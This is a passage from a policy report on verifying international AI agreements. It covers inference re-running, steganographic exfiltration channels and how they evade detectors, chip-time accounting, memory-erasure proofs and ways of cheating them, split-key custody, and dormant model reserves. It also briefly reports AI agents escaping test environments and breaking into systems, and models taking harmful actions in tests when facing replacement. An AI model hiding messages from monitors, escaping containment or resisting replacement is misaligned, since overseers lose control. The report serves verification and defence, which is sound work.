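Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data, would give more certainty. But Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. With another, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take more than a month. Both are too slow to check a trillion-weight model with millions of users.

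### False alarms and hidden messages

A treaty needs a test that rarely accuses an honest party, but honest data centres produce many small mismatches when their models' answers are re-run. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) re-ran answers from four open models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. They found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference, so inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse everyone, including honest parties.

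The paper studies a server that hides data in its answers by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. Each choice can carry a little information to someone who knows the code. Norvane could use this method to evade a ban on use by hiding a forbidden model's results in an approved model's answers, and the fingerprints at the edge of the data centre would look normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, suggested that re-running answers could nearly close this channel. It estimated that its detector would cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what a server could otherwise send. In its example, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%, so the rate is unclear by up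 to a factor of 100.

The older detector did much worse in the 2026 tests. The researchers set it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not specified. With this rule, it raised false alarms in at least 98% of simulated honest sequences of 250 answers and never caught an attacker who didn't know the seed.

The replacement collects evidence over many answers and gives more weight to mismatches that rounding can't easily explain. The researchers designed it to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided the questions and equipment stay similar to those used to calibrate it. It raised no false alarms in the honest sequences, and it caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed did better. On one model, they sent 0.03 bits per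 token for 250 answers, and the test missed them in all 1,000 simulations.

At the average length of those answers, 0.03 bits per token comes to about 2,100 bits, or two or three sentences of text. Leaking a terabyte of weights at that rate would take far too long, but a useful idea from one night's work might fit in that much text.

Limiting how much data can leave a data centre helps in the same uneven way. A fairly tight cap would slow down anyone trying to move a model to chips that inspectors don't know about, and a data centre that only answers questions could still work under it, because text takes up little data. But no practical cap would stop the model's output from leaving if it were only a few sentences long.

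### Accounting for chip time

If 5% of its chip time were unaccounted for, Norvane could not use that time to retrain its forbidden model from scratch, but it could still use the model heavily. Five percent of 50,000 chips is 2,500, enough to run 156 copies around the clock.

To rule out even one permanent copy, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.97% of the chip time. Norvane's night in March used 160 of the 84 million chip-hours that its chips provide in ten weeks, too few for any accounting to detect. Inference is also harder to account for than training, because even a busy service has quiet hours and owners keep spare chips ready for sudden demand. Those spare chips are an obvious place to hide a forbidden job.

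An agreement could make this easier by requiring owners to switch off idle chips or fill them with work that inspectors can re-run, though either would cost money. Accounting could still give good evidence against large-scale use, since a thousand copies would take up nearly a third of Norvane's chips.

### Who has to trust whom

The studies of re-running by Karvonen and colleagues, Rinberg and colleagues, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address a different setting from a treaty, mostly a customer checking a provider or a company protecting itself from a hacked server. Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of all three. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs are genuine, that the verifying computer is honest, and that the attacker can't predict which answers it will check or get access to the hardware.

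Under a treaty, the suspect is the company or its government, and it owns the building. Inspectors would therefore have to establish every one of those assumptions against an opponent with physical access. The fingerprinting device is meant to do this for the logs, but someone must still make sure that the taps cover every cable and that nobody has hidden a radio transmitter. Both sides would have to trust the verifying computer, as they would when verifying training, and here it would also hold customers' conversations.

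Inspectors also have no technical way to check sixteen chips they don't know exist. For those chips, Baker and colleagues' human methods are the main hope, though they are less effective at detecting the use of a model than its training. One engineer might be able to load and run a finished model for a night, so there may be nobody else who could report it.

### Rules on internal use

Governments have begun to regulate what companies do with models before selling them, but mostly by asking for information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. That definition excludes internal use, which the law covers separately. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their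 oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, developers regularly send California summaries of their internal use of models. The public doesn't receive these summaries, and developers don't need permission to use a model internally. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 and a separate voluntary safety policy, which goes further than the law in places.

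The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a model it never sells. This came into dispute after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other systems. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes a test in which the model got out by accident.

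In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that US federal law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports that power but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

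Amodei's proposal would also require companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry, which is weaker than requiring them. For now, the companies decide on the terms.

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff members have employee-like access, which Anthropic compared to that of bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,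 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Embedded evaluators probably have the best chance of any outsiders of noticing a session like Norvane's. They can ask which models exist, read usage logs if their access covers them, and talk informally with engineers. They still depend on the company to log usage honestly, and six people can't follow everything that happens at a company of Anthropic's size. Redactions can also remove what readers most need, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Nationality is the bigger problem for a treaty, because the Chinese government would hardly accept an American organisation's word that an American company had left a model switched off.

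### What Anthropic promised in November

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three commitments that provide a practical test of these difficulties. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model, had paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

The pretraining delay is a temporary promise not to develop a model. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

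Outsiders can't confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post about the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would expose a fake pause. Power readings from Anthropic's data centres wouldn't show whether the pause was real, since the later stages also keep chips busy. An embedded evaluator could learn more by comparing the training logs with plans from before November.

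Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The claims are compatible because a company can lose several weeks against its competitors while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities hardly slows. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

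The pause in general release is much easier to check. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. If Anthropic released a new model for sale, the public would know within hours. It could in theory sell a stronger model under an old name, but customers could test for that. Karvonen and colleagues describe a statistical method that compares two sets of answers without needing the model's weights, so a customer could save answers today and compare them with next month's.

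But a pause in general release doesn't restrict use by partners or staff. Anthropic could finish another model, use it internally every day and offer it to fifty companies without breaking this promise. If the pause lasts, it may well increase the number of dormant models.

The 14-day wait does restrict internal use, and it is the hardest of the three to verify. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and only to research meant to make future models more capable. Someone has to decide when training ended, whether the model was enough of an advance and what each project was for. A program that the model writes to help test safety might later become part of the next training run. No outsider can see any of this from the company's products, power use or network traffic.

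The wait could still have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to set a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Lifland estimated that this would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Otherwise, a company could advance in many small steps and claim that no single model was enough of an advance to trigger the wait.

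Anthropic is also setting up highly restricted groups of chips for running and training its most sensitive models. They are meant to make theft harder, but they could help with verification too. If a new model were allowed to run only on those chips during its 14 days, an embedded evaluator would have one set of access records to check, and any copy found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

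## Can model weights be verifiably destroyed or locked away?

Inspectors can test whether a particular machine still holds a model's weights, and engineers have begun to try such a test on AI hardware. But the test can't rule out a copy on a drive the inspectors have never seen. This is the same problem as checking whether Syria's list was complete, and inspectors can only collect records and testimony until a hidden copy seems unlikely.

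Parties could instead lock the weights away, for example by encrypting them and splitting the key between two governments. This secures the copies the owner hands over but does nothing about any it has kept.

### Proving that one machine is empty

Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and the data stay there until something overwrites them. Even if the owner overwrites the weights, an inspector who uses the machine to confirm this has to trust software that the owner controls.

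A proof of secure erasure gets around this by filling the machine with something else. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a simple version:

1. The inspector finds out how much memory the machine has.
2. The inspector sends exactly that much random data, and the machine stores it over whatever was there.
3. The inspector asks for one randomly chosen block of the data and times the reply.
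4. The inspector repeats this with other blocks, and accepts the proof only if every reply is correct and arrives in time.

Nobody can compress random data, so a machine that holds all of it has no room for anything else. To keep some of the weights, a cheater has to throw away some of the random data and hope that the inspector never asks for it. If a share d of the blocks is missing, the chance of passing r challenges is about:

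(1 − d)ʳ

Suppose Norvane, the company in the earlier examples, tries to keep its forbidden model on a server with 15 terabytes of storage. It could store the full two-terabyte file or a compressed version. If the forbidden model is a slightly altered version of a permitted one, Norvane could store only the differences.

| What Norvane keeps | Share of the storage | Chance of passing 50 challenges | Chance of passing 200 |
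|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 TB | 13.3% | 0.08% | Practically zero |
| Weights compressed to four bits each, 0.5 TB | 3.3% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Differences from a permitted model, 1 GB | 0.007% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The test is very good at finding a whole model but poor at finding a small remnant. The inspector would need about 45,000 challenges to have a 95% chance of catching the one-gigabyte file. At a millisecond each, those would take only 45 seconds, so the number of challenges is not the main difficulty.

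A bigger problem is that the machine could pass the random data to another computer, keep the weights, and fetch each answer when the inspector asks for it. Designers of earlier protocols assumed the machine was completely isolated, for instance inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a time limit can replace the cage, as long as any other computer helping the machine is too far away to receive the question and return the answer in time.

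A server under inspection could cheat by fetching data from a neighbouring server instead of its own memory. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya puts the time to read a server's own memory at 70 to 200 billionths of a second, and the time to fetch data from another server at one to two millionths. A well-placed timer should be able to detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated this over a data centre's network. Without a working timing check, inspectors would have to disconnect the servers from one another.

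The inspector also has to know the machine's true capacity. Solid-state drives contain spare memory beyond their advertised size, often 7% or more, to replace parts that wear out. On 15 terabytes, 7% is about one terabyte. That is enough to hold Norvane's model at one byte per weight, if the company can rewrite the drives' internal software to use the space. Cankaya lists this spare capacity among the open problems.

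Even a perfect result applies only to one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines a protocol as successful if, at some step, the machine's whole writable memory matches the inspector's data. Norvane could therefore pass at noon and reload the model from a hidden drive an hour later.

### Trying it on AI servers

Computer scientists developed memory-erasure protocols to clear malicious software from cheap connected gadgets. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of them on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. All three devices could run them, though the slow ones took several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. The researchers did not aim to defeat forensic laboratories, which can sometimes recover traces of old data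 and which a government that wanted its model back would have.

An AI server with 15 terabytes of storage has about 34 million times as much to erase as that microcontroller, so sending enough random data to fill it is slow. Engineers at the design firm Amodo have tried an alternative from Bursuc and colleagues, in which the inspector sends only a short starting number and the server uses it to calculate the data that fills its storage.

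A cheater could then discard some of the filler and recalculate it when asked. To prevent this, the engineers made each stored value depend on a web of earlier ones, so that restoring a missing value takes longer than the time limit. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* explains that their processor could do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in the one millisecond allowed for a reply, and that they chose a web in which restoring a value takes at least 65,536.

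Building a single web for 130 gibibytes of memory would have taken about 61 hours, so the engineers divided the memory into many small webs. From tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, they estimated that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. The maker rated their test drive at writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full. At that speed, writing 15 terabytes would take more than a day.

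Inspectors would have to wipe everything at the same time, because otherwise Norvane could move the weights to another disk before they reached it. Network switches also contain memory, and the engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe it. They expect to leave less than one gibibyte of a server unwiped, mainly the operating system and drivers. That is far too little space for a model with a trillion weights, but it could hold the one-gigabyte file of differences, or the key to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere.

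*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a supporting test. A chip reads its own memory much faster than memory elsewhere in the server, so the time it takes to process a large block of data indicates where the data are. The method doesn't require trusting the chip or the server around it, but the researchers describe their measurements as indicators of use, not as proofs.

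Shredding disks is probably better than wiping them. Inspectors could count the drives and watch the owner destroy them, and would then not need to worry about spare capacity. Drives are cheap compared with the chips beside them. The owner would presumably want to keep the chips, which are also quicker to wipe.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Before inspectors watch Norvane erase a file, they need to know that the file contains the forbidden model and not a decoy. They can confirm this with a cryptographic fingerprint of the model if somebody recorded it early enough. Cankaya suggests that developers register fingerprints of all their checkpoints, during and after training, with at least one independent body. If Norvane had done this, it could not later present a different file as the registered model.

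If no early fingerprint exists, inspectors could load the file into a sealed computer and test whether it reproduces answers the model gave months earlier, using the re-running methods designed for checking inference. Norvane would struggle to build a decoy that matched thousands of old answers word for word. The test would only work if Norvane had kept those answers and the seeds used to generate them, and had served the model to someone whose records the inspectors trust.

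Fingerprints can also help an honest company find forgotten copies. Large companies back up their data automatically, and Norvane's engineers may not know where all the backups are. A program could calculate the fingerprint of every large file on the company's storage and report any match.

But a fingerprint can't help inspectors find a file that nobody shows them. If Norvane keeps a copy on a drive in a safe, inspectors have nothing to calculate the fingerprint from. A scan of Norvane's declared storage would also miss a copy that it had altered or encrypted. The network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* could help show that nobody has sent a two-terabyte file out of a data centre since the taps were installed. They have no record of the months before, when Norvane could copy the model freely.

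### Iraq destroyed its weapons and could not prove it

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, UNSCOM, was to supervise the destruction. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice, copy any document, interview staff and take samples, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor.

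Iraq declared part of its arsenal and secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq admitted this on 19 March 1992, when it told inspectors about 89 missiles and various chemical weapons it had never declared and said that most of them no longer existed.

The inspectors dug up the destruction sites and tried to count the remains. Their results appear in a report circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999). Iraq had made 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of them, including 157 filled with biological agents. Because of the state of the remains, inspectors could not account for about 500 bombs. They also found no trace of about 50 conventional missile warheads, and Iraq produced no documents for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel that it said it had destroyed.

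Iraq made its position worse. It planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some of the sites, according to a document in the Iraq collection of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, a general who had run the weapons programmes, left the country, and inspectors obtained a large cache of papers showing that Iraq had misled them for four years. UNSCOM had to revise favourable findings it had based on Iraq's word.

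Three years later, an inspector found a record of chemical munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared using, so 6,000 more might have been left in 1991 than anyone had assumed. Iraqi officials took the document back. The following month, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information. The Arms Control Association counts thousands of chemical warheads that Iraq claimed, without proof, to have used, lost or destroyed.

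After the United States invaded in 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found some old chemical shells but no weapons stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's central claim had therefore been roughly true for years, but inspectors with extraordinary powers were right not to accept it, because Iraq had lied so often and kept so little evidence.

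### South Africa kept enough records

South Africa also dismantled its weapons in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of its six completed nuclear bombs and a partly built seventh in February 1990. By September 1991 workers had removed the highly enriched uranium, melted it down and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa's inspection agreement took effect ten days later, and its first declaration did not mention the bombs. De Klerk did not disclose them until 24 March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the classified documents.

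At that point South Africa's case resembled Iraq's, but South Africa had kept the most important records. The IAEA had already asked for the historical operating and accounting records of the two enrichment plants, and in 1992 its calculations had shown apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 at both. After de Klerk's announcement, its inspectors could investigate openly. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports the results.

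Inspectors went through thousands of records from the pilot plant that had made the bomb material, including those from periods when it stood idle. They calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, allowing for unusual chemical losses, and the total was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. They also audited the transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built the bombs, and concluded that Armscor had returned all the weapons-grade uranium.

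The inspectors compared the log books that engineers had kept while building the bombs with handwritten lists of what workers had taken apart, and checked the numbers on surviving components against both. They also interviewed senior staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. By September 1993 they had carried out more than 150 inspections.

Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into South Africa's nuclear programme, or how workers dismantled its first, experimental bomb. The IAEA wrote only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium figures were consistent. It confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, according to South African History Online. But Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*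 that the IAEA first said it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material in the country in its statement for 2010, 17 years after de Klerk's speech.

Cooperation clearly helped, and it also helped that the inspectors were looking for uranium. A plant can't produce more uranium-235 than goes into it, and removing ten kilograms from a store leaves ten kilograms less. Inspectors could therefore look for a hidden bomb by checking whether any uranium was unaccounted for.

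### What a laboratory could offer

A laboratory could assemble similar evidence about a deleted model, but each kind is weaker.

| In South Africa | In an AI laboratory | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Operating records of the enrichment plant | Training logs, checkpoints and records of chip use | They show which models existed, not how many copies |
| Records of uranium transfers | Logs of storage, network traffic and access to the weights | Copying leaves the original unchanged |
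| Bomb log books and component numbers | Register of models, drives and backups | An unregistered drive looks like any other |
| Interviews with senior staff | Interviews with the people who trained, stored and guarded the model | One engineer can make a copy alone |
| Visits to any site | Visits to data centres, offices and cloud providers | A drive fits in a pocket |

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal a secret copy, and inspectors depend heavily on the logs. The size of the file helps a little, because a two-terabyte transfer would normally leave traces in the storage system, the network equipment and perhaps a cloud provider's bills. To hide the transfer, Norvane would have to alter all of these records consistently, and some of them belong to other companies.

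Norvane's logs would be even harder to alter undetected if the company had to deposit fingerprints of them with an outside body every day. If it changed March's logs in June, they would no longer match the fingerprints deposited in March. This would not reveal a copy made by an engineer who had switched off logging first, but inspectors could at least ask about the gap in the record.

Baker and colleagues note that interviews work only if accomplices can't lie undetected, and that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal. Laboratories are easier to check than weapons programmes in one respect, because their staff often move to competitors. Iraq kept its own officials quiet for four years, but Norvane's government would find it harder to do the same with a former engineer. A copy of the weights that only two people know about may still stay secret.

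South Africa's inspectors also wanted the remaining sensitive parts destroyed so thoroughly that restoring them would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building new ones. If an agreement applied that standard to AI, Norvane would have to delete its finished weights, any late checkpoints (such as one from the last week of training), and any compressed versions and saved answers.

That creates a conflict over records, because the training logs that help prove what Norvane built also contain much of the information needed to build it again. The IAEA had the same problem with the bomb archives and recommended keeping them for three months in case questions came up, then destroying them. An AI agreement could do something similar, or have the logs sealed after the inspection. Iraq's case suggests that three months may be too short if the parties don't trust each other, since some of the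 most important questions there came up years later.

### Companies that had to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has already made companies delete AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete any models and algorithms developed with those customers' biometric data.

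WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW had to delete the information and any models built with it, and pay a $1.5 million fine. In 2023 the FTC acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models that it or others had built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them too. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

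The FTC checked compliance mostly by reviewing documents. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the orders generally required compliance reports and let the FTC demand records and question staff. A company that broke its order faced large fines. The orders did not require a technical test to confirm that the models were gone, and nobody would have searched employees' homes for copies.

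This was probably good enough for the FTC's purposes. None of these companies had much reason to risk prison for an old face recognition model, which would have been of little use if they could not sell it openly. But a government that secretly keeps a frontier AI model could use it without selling anything, and no foreign court could punish its officials for a false statement. Rite Aid's duty to contact the recipients of its data is still worth copying. An agreement could require Norvane to name every partner, evaluator and cloud provider that ever received the weights, and inspectors could ask each of them for confirmation.

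### Splitting the key

If destruction is impossible to prove, or a party refuses to give up its model, custody may be an alternative. The owner encrypts the weights with a key, a long random number, and no single party keeps the whole key.

Dividing a key in two is easy. Suppose the key is 1011. Norvane's government receives a random share, 0110. The other government receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the governments compare their shares by the same rule, they get 1011 back. Either share alone is useless, because all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely. A real key has 256 digits, too many to guess.

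The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a secret among several parties so that only some of them have to agree to recover it. For example, a secret of 7 can be represented by a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 4 at each step. Three parties each receive one of the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can work out the line and its starting height, but one height alone fits lines with many different starting points. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that makes every starting point equally likely.) With a neutral country or an international body as the third party, neither side could block access alone, and losing one share would not destroy the model.

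The key must never exist anywhere that one party can copy it. If Norvane creates the key and hands out the shares, it can keep the original. Instead, the governments could each supply a random number to a sealed machine, which would combine them into a key, encrypt the weights, and undergo the erasure test described above. The test suits this machine much better than a whole data centre, because the machine is small, both sides know what is in it, and nothing is connected to it.

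OpenAI's encrypted prototype, by comparison, has only one lock, and presumably OpenAI holds the key.

### Vaults and joint access

Governments could also lock up the drives. The encrypted weights would go into a room with no network connection, behind two locks, with cameras and numbered seals from both sides. Inspectors would check the file's fingerprint when it arrived and at regular intervals afterwards.

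Seals and cameras can show that someone has opened the room, but they can't undo any copying. If the vault is in Norvane's country, soldiers could break in and leave within an hour. They would have the whole model if the weights were unencrypted, but if the weights were encrypted and the other government held half the key, they couldn't use what they took. A vault therefore adds fairly little to a split key, though it makes it harder for a thief to take the encrypted file and wait for someone to find a flaw in the encryption.

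Joint access is the hardest part, because the weights must be decrypted before a chip can use them. Suppose the two governments agree that safety researchers may study Norvane's model for a week. Both would supply their shares to an isolated computer, which would decrypt the weights in its memory and run only software that both had approved. At the end of the week, inspectors would release an agreed summary and run another erasure test on the computer.

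Parts of a system for locking away model weights already exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how a chip can prove which software it is running before it receives a model's decryption key. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes chips whose rules can change only through a secure procedure that several parties control. The procedure is meant for rules such as limits on training, but it could also protect a decryption key, so that the chip would not load the model without both governments' signatures.

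The key must be stored somewhere safe inside the computer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure. The enclosure would have a filtered power supply, because attackers can make a chip misbehave by disturbing its power. Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that destroy the chip if they detect tampering. Engineers still have to build good ones, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure first among its projects for future work.

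None of these locks affects copies made before the agreement. Encrypting a file produces a second file, and Norvane could hand over the encrypted one while keeping the original. Inspectors would therefore need the same logs, interviews and registers as after a deletion. An owner that hasn't lost the model for good may have slightly less reason to hide a copy, but it would still have a reason to do so because it can't use the locked copy on its own.

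The exception is a model whose weights were encrypted by the developer's chips during training, with a key that has never left protected hardware. Every backup of such a model is encrypted, so destroying the key makes all the copies useless. Inspectors would have to establish that the key never leaked and that nobody saved an unencrypted copy, which is difficult but much easier than searching the world for drives. This can't help with the models that laboratories hold today unless they were already stored this way, so it would be most useful for future models.

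### The risk of theft

Only a completely deleted model is impossible to steal, and a dormant model on an ordinary server is a comparatively easy target. Splitting the key makes theft much harder while the model stays locked, because a thief needs both the encrypted file and enough shares of the key. But the other government already holds one share, so it would need to steal only the file and Norvane's share to gain a model that it may never have been able to build. Under a two-of-three arrangement, it could also try to bribe the neutral party for a share.

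Weights are most vulnerable to theft while the model is running. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that they remain exposed in the memory of AI chips then, even when encryption protects the data traveling between chips. It proposes splitting the weights and scattering the pieces through memory, so that an attacker who copies the raw contents can't easily reassemble them. That makes theft harder, but the chip must still be able to locate the pieces.

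Monfared and colleagues doubt the chips' built-in protections. Researchers have broken Nvidia's protections at low cost, and Nvidia says it does not try to stop advanced physical attacks. A company that fears remote hackers may accept that. In joint custody, however, the likely attacker is the government of the country where the computer is located, which has plenty of time and laboratories.

For that reason, the building matters as much as the chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that connects separate parts of the system through data diodes, devices that physically limit information to flowing in one direction. RAND thinks engineers could build such a centre now with proven technology. Its fixed software, few connections and limited physical access would make it unattractive to ordinary customers, but would hardly be a burden for researchers who open a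 locked model a few times a year.

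## Would reserves of AI capability steady an agreement or undermine it?

A party that locks a forbidden model away instead of deleting it has a reserve it can use if the agreement fails. Whether reserves make an agreement safer depends mainly on how long a lead must last to be decisive. If one side would need several months alone with a forbidden model to gain an irreversible advantage, reserves on both sides discourage cheating, because the other side could have its own model running long before then. If a few days would be enough, reserves give each side a reason to restart its model first.

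### Why a party would keep a dormant model

The most obvious reason to keep a dormant model is insurance. If a rival cheats or the agreement collapses, a party that has deleted its best model would start weeks behind one that hasn't. A stored model is also a bargaining chip. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief, and a government could likewise offer to destroy a model, though only once.

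Other motives for keeping a model in reserve have less to do with rivals. A defender can use a strong model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker with a similar model finds them, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Safety researchers want old models to compare with new ones. A company that has spent heavily on training would like to sell the model if the limit rises.

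Some people also worry that deleting a model could wrong the model itself. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives possible harm to models as the most speculative of four reasons. The others are users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and safety, because some Claude models in fictional test scenarios took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

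Storing a model file costs little, but the cost of serving old models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The update does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models.

A non-retention rule that covered any of these models would force Anthropic to break its promise to keep their weights. Encrypted storage with a split key would not, because Anthropic did not promise to run the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, pointed out that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic fails. An agreement would also have to cover that possibility, because a bankrupt company's models could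 end up with anyone.

### Smallpox virus, kept for research

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, hold the last official stocks of the virus. In 1996, the Assembly set a date for destroying them, then postponed it repeatedly so that scientists could work on countermeasures, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*. In 2007, it asked for a major review in 2010 of which research was still essential, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

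The review did not settle whether to destroy the stocks, which still exist. At the 2011 meeting, Iran led a group of countries that wanted them destroyed immediately. These countries argued that the virus could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011). The United States and Russia, which own the stocks, wanted to wait five years before choosing a date. The members compromised on three years and repeated that the stocks should be destroyed once "crucial research" was finished, according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011).

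Destroying the official smallpox stocks would not have eliminated every sample of the virus. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Three years later, Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they ordered by mail. As building viruses gets easier, destroying stocks protects people less, just as deleting a model matters less when retraining gets cheaper.

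The smallpox case suggests that a research exemption without an end date may become permanent. Scientists can nearly always propose another useful study, and the countries that held the virus stocks were among those deciding whether to keep them. Owners would be more tempted to keep a forbidden AI model, because it could make money and help build its successor, whereas smallpox virus earns its owners almost nothing.

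### Factories that deter factories

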